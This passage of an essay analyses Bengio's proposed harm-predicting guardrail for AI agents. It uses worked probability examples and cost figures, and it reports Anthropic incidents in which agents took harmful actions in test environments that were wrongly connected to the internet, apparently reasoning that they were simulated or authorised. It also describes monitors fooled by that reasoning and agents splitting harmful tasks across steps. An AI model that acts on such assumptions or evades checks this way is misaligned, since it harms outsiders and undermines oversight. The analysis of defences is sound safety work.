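As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 percent of supposedly isolated test environments are connected to the internet by mistake. A proposed action has a 50 percent chance of harming someone if the surroundings are real, and no chance if they are simulated. The risk of harm is then 0.5 percent, so a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold allows the action.

The agent then receives a reply that is 11 times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. The odds that the surroundings are real rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10 percent. The risk of the same action is now

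$$0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.05,$$

and the guardrail blocks it. The agent would be right to say that it is probably in a simulation, but a 10 percent chance of being wrong is too high for an action this dangerous. The guardrail does not have to settle whether the surroundings are real. It only has to keep the 10 percent in the calculation.

The proposed rewriting of the context should help with this. The predictor would receive "you have no internet access" as a claim by the people who wrote the test, which is sometimes wrong, and the agent's statements about a simulation as things the agent wrote. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The rewriting is meant to prevent such failures, but nobody has published a test of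 whether it does.

#### What the case does not settle

Some existing monitors did well on the same incidents. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. The cybersecurity classifiers built for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in the automatic mode of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would have blocked two. A harm predictor would have to improve on these results to be worth buying. However, three incidents are too few to show how good a classifier is. One that missed 60 percent of such incidents would still catch all three about 6 percent of the time.

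The simulation calculation would not have helped with Claude Opus 4.7. That model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For this case H has to mention permission, for example "the agent enters a system whose owner has not agreed to the test". H also has to mention permission for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

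A strict guardrail would also interrupt many genuine simulations. With the invented figures, it would block the action whenever the probability that the environment was real exceeded 2 percent, so most of the exercises it stopped could be harmless. A tester could easily check the network connection and let the exercise continue. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Proper isolation would therefore have been the simpler protection, and a guardrail would have been useful as a second layer when the isolation failed.

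The incidents also show the advantage of checking actions before they run, since a later review can reveal what went wrong but cannot undo it. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, and Claude did a second check on 9.2 million of them.

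### Whether it would arrive in time

Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to come too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. In his 2025 talk, Bengio cited a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measured the length of tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length the best systems could complete had doubled every seven months over about five years. From this trend, Bengio projected that AI would reach human level within another five years. At the same rate, the tasks would become almost 20 times as long between LawZero's launch in June 2025 and the end of 2027, the year of its planned demonstrations. If the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, the level of capability LawZero needs to reach is rising quickly.

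When Wiblin raised the problem of time, Bengio answered that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try the approach even without a guarantee that it will be ready. He added that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. This is a good argument for funding Scientist AI alongside other methods, but not a reason to expect it to be finished in time. In October, Bengio wrote that LawZero lacks time and people.

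The first guardrail can be an adapted version of an existing model. LawZero can deliver this part of its proposal soonest, but it has the weakest theoretical support, so its advantage over existing monitors is the least certain.

Timing matters most inside the AI companies. Bengio's most urgent request is that they not use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation, because a deceptive system could leave hidden weaknesses in its successor. Wiblin expects companies to automate the research anyway and rely on the AI to monitor itself. A guardrail could check the research agents' actions, but this would be a difficult first use. A change to a training program may cause harm months later in a different model, and the predictor would have few past cases to learn from.

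### Who pays for a needless veto

Whether a company gains from a guardrail depends on how often its agents would otherwise do damage. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail needlessly blocks 1 percent of them. If each needless block costs $50, they cost the company $500 a day. Suppose the guardrail also stops 90 percent of dangerous actions, each of which would destroy $5,000 worth of records. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the guardrail prevents $4,500 of damage a day, for a net gain of $4,000. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, it prevents only $45 of damage a day, and the company loses money. The company breaks even when about one action in 9,000 is dangerous.

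This calculation includes only the company's own losses. In the incidents at Anthropic, the damage was to outsiders, and a catastrophe would harm almost everybody. A company that considers only its own costs and savings will therefore install too little protection against the harms that worry Bengio most.

Competition further discourages adoption. Bengio describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the choice that is rational for itself and the result is bad for all. Suppose two companies sell similar agents. Each earns 10 if both install the guardrail, and 8 if neither does, because accidents drive customers away. If only one installs it, that company earns 7 and its rival earns 12. Each company earns more without the guardrail whatever the other does, so neither installs it and both earn 8 instead of 10.

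A law that binds both companies would solve this, and insurance could too. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If an insurer covered only companies with a guardrail, and the cover were worth 3 to each of them, a company whose rival had a guardrail would get 13 with one and 12 without. If the rival had none, the company would get 10 with a guardrail and 8 without. For this to work, insurers would need evidence that the guardrail reduces claims.

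Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems because its training aims at the truth. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would presumably already be investing in the method. Bengio replied that companies did not yet understand it, because he had not published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to what they already do. The first reason has been weaker since the paper came out in July. No leading developer appears to have announced that it will install the guardrail. Wiblin suggested that a company that is falling behind might take the risk, since it has less to lose. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a candidate.

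### Developers who leave it out

A guardrail, however accurate its predictions, cannot protect anyone from an agent that runs without it. Bengio noted in his 2025 talk that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and delete the code that imposes safety conditions. In the interview, he mentioned people who would like AI to replace humanity and who could remove the guardrail.

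For this reason Bengio wants international agreements as well as technical work. In the simplest treaty he describes, countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident. But whether developers adopt the guardrail also depends on political action, and in October he wrote that he does not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies are asking for it.

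The proposal is therefore strongest when the party that controls the agent also suffers from its mistakes and wants to prevent them, as with the company and its server.

### Several agents at once

The incidents at Anthropic each involved a model working alone. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes other recent incidents in which agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. A guardrail that checks one agent at a time can miss harm that agents cause together.

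This can happen without any coordination. Suppose the company's agent proposes to delete a directory because the backup supplier has a copy. That same afternoon, the supplier's agent proposes to delete that copy because the customer still has the original. Each company's guardrail estimates the risk of permanent loss at 0.004 because another copy exists, so both guardrails allow the deletions and the data are lost.

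Within one company, the scaffold can prevent this by approving actions one at a time and recording each approval in a log that every later check includes. After the first deletion, the estimated risk of the second would rise to nearly 1. To share such a log, two companies would have to show each other what their agents are doing, which they may regard as confidential. Without a shared log, the predictor can still allow for what the other company's agent might do. If it estimates a 3 percent chance that the supplier will delete its copy, the risk of the customer's deletion is about 0.03, which is enough for the guardrail to block it. The guardrail would also block every similar deletion, although almost all of them would be harmless.

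Cooperating agents can deliberately divide a harmful task so that each step looks ordinary. Checking every combination of agents is impractical, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The predictor would have to detect the plan from several agents' histories, and the scaffold would have to identify which histories belong together.

Using several predictors is also a problem, because the safety theorem covers only one. But if every company used the same predictor, one blind spot would affect all of their guardrails.

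### What to ask for before relying on it

A company that buys such a guardrail, or a regulator that has to approve one, could ask the seller for the following:

1. The exact wording of H, the threshold and the default action after a veto. The seller should also list similar harms that H leaves out, such as making the data public without losing them.
2. A description of how the predictor was made. If the seller relies on the safety theorem, the training records should show that developers never chose between versions by what happened after deployment.
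3. Results of calibration tests with the buyer's own agents on disposable copies of the buyer's systems, above all for actions with estimates near the threshold.
4. A comparison with existing monitors on the same actions, with the same computing budget and the same rate of needless vetoes. Without this, nobody can tell whether the new training has improved anything.
5. Replays of known incidents, with the agent's written reasoning included, removed and replaced by false reassurance. An unsupported reassurance should hardly change the estimate.
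6. Tests against agents that developers have trained to get past the guardrail, including groups of agents that share a task. The report should say how many attempts they made.
7. Evidence that no action can reach the outside world without a check, and a record of everyone who can change the threshold or override a veto.

Outsiders should run at least some of these tests. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a useful model because it gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, which would be long enough to test a guardrail for ordinary data loss but too short to confirm a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a disaster. For harms like that, a regulator should also restrict what the agent can reach, starting with the network isolation that failed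 in Anthropic's tests.
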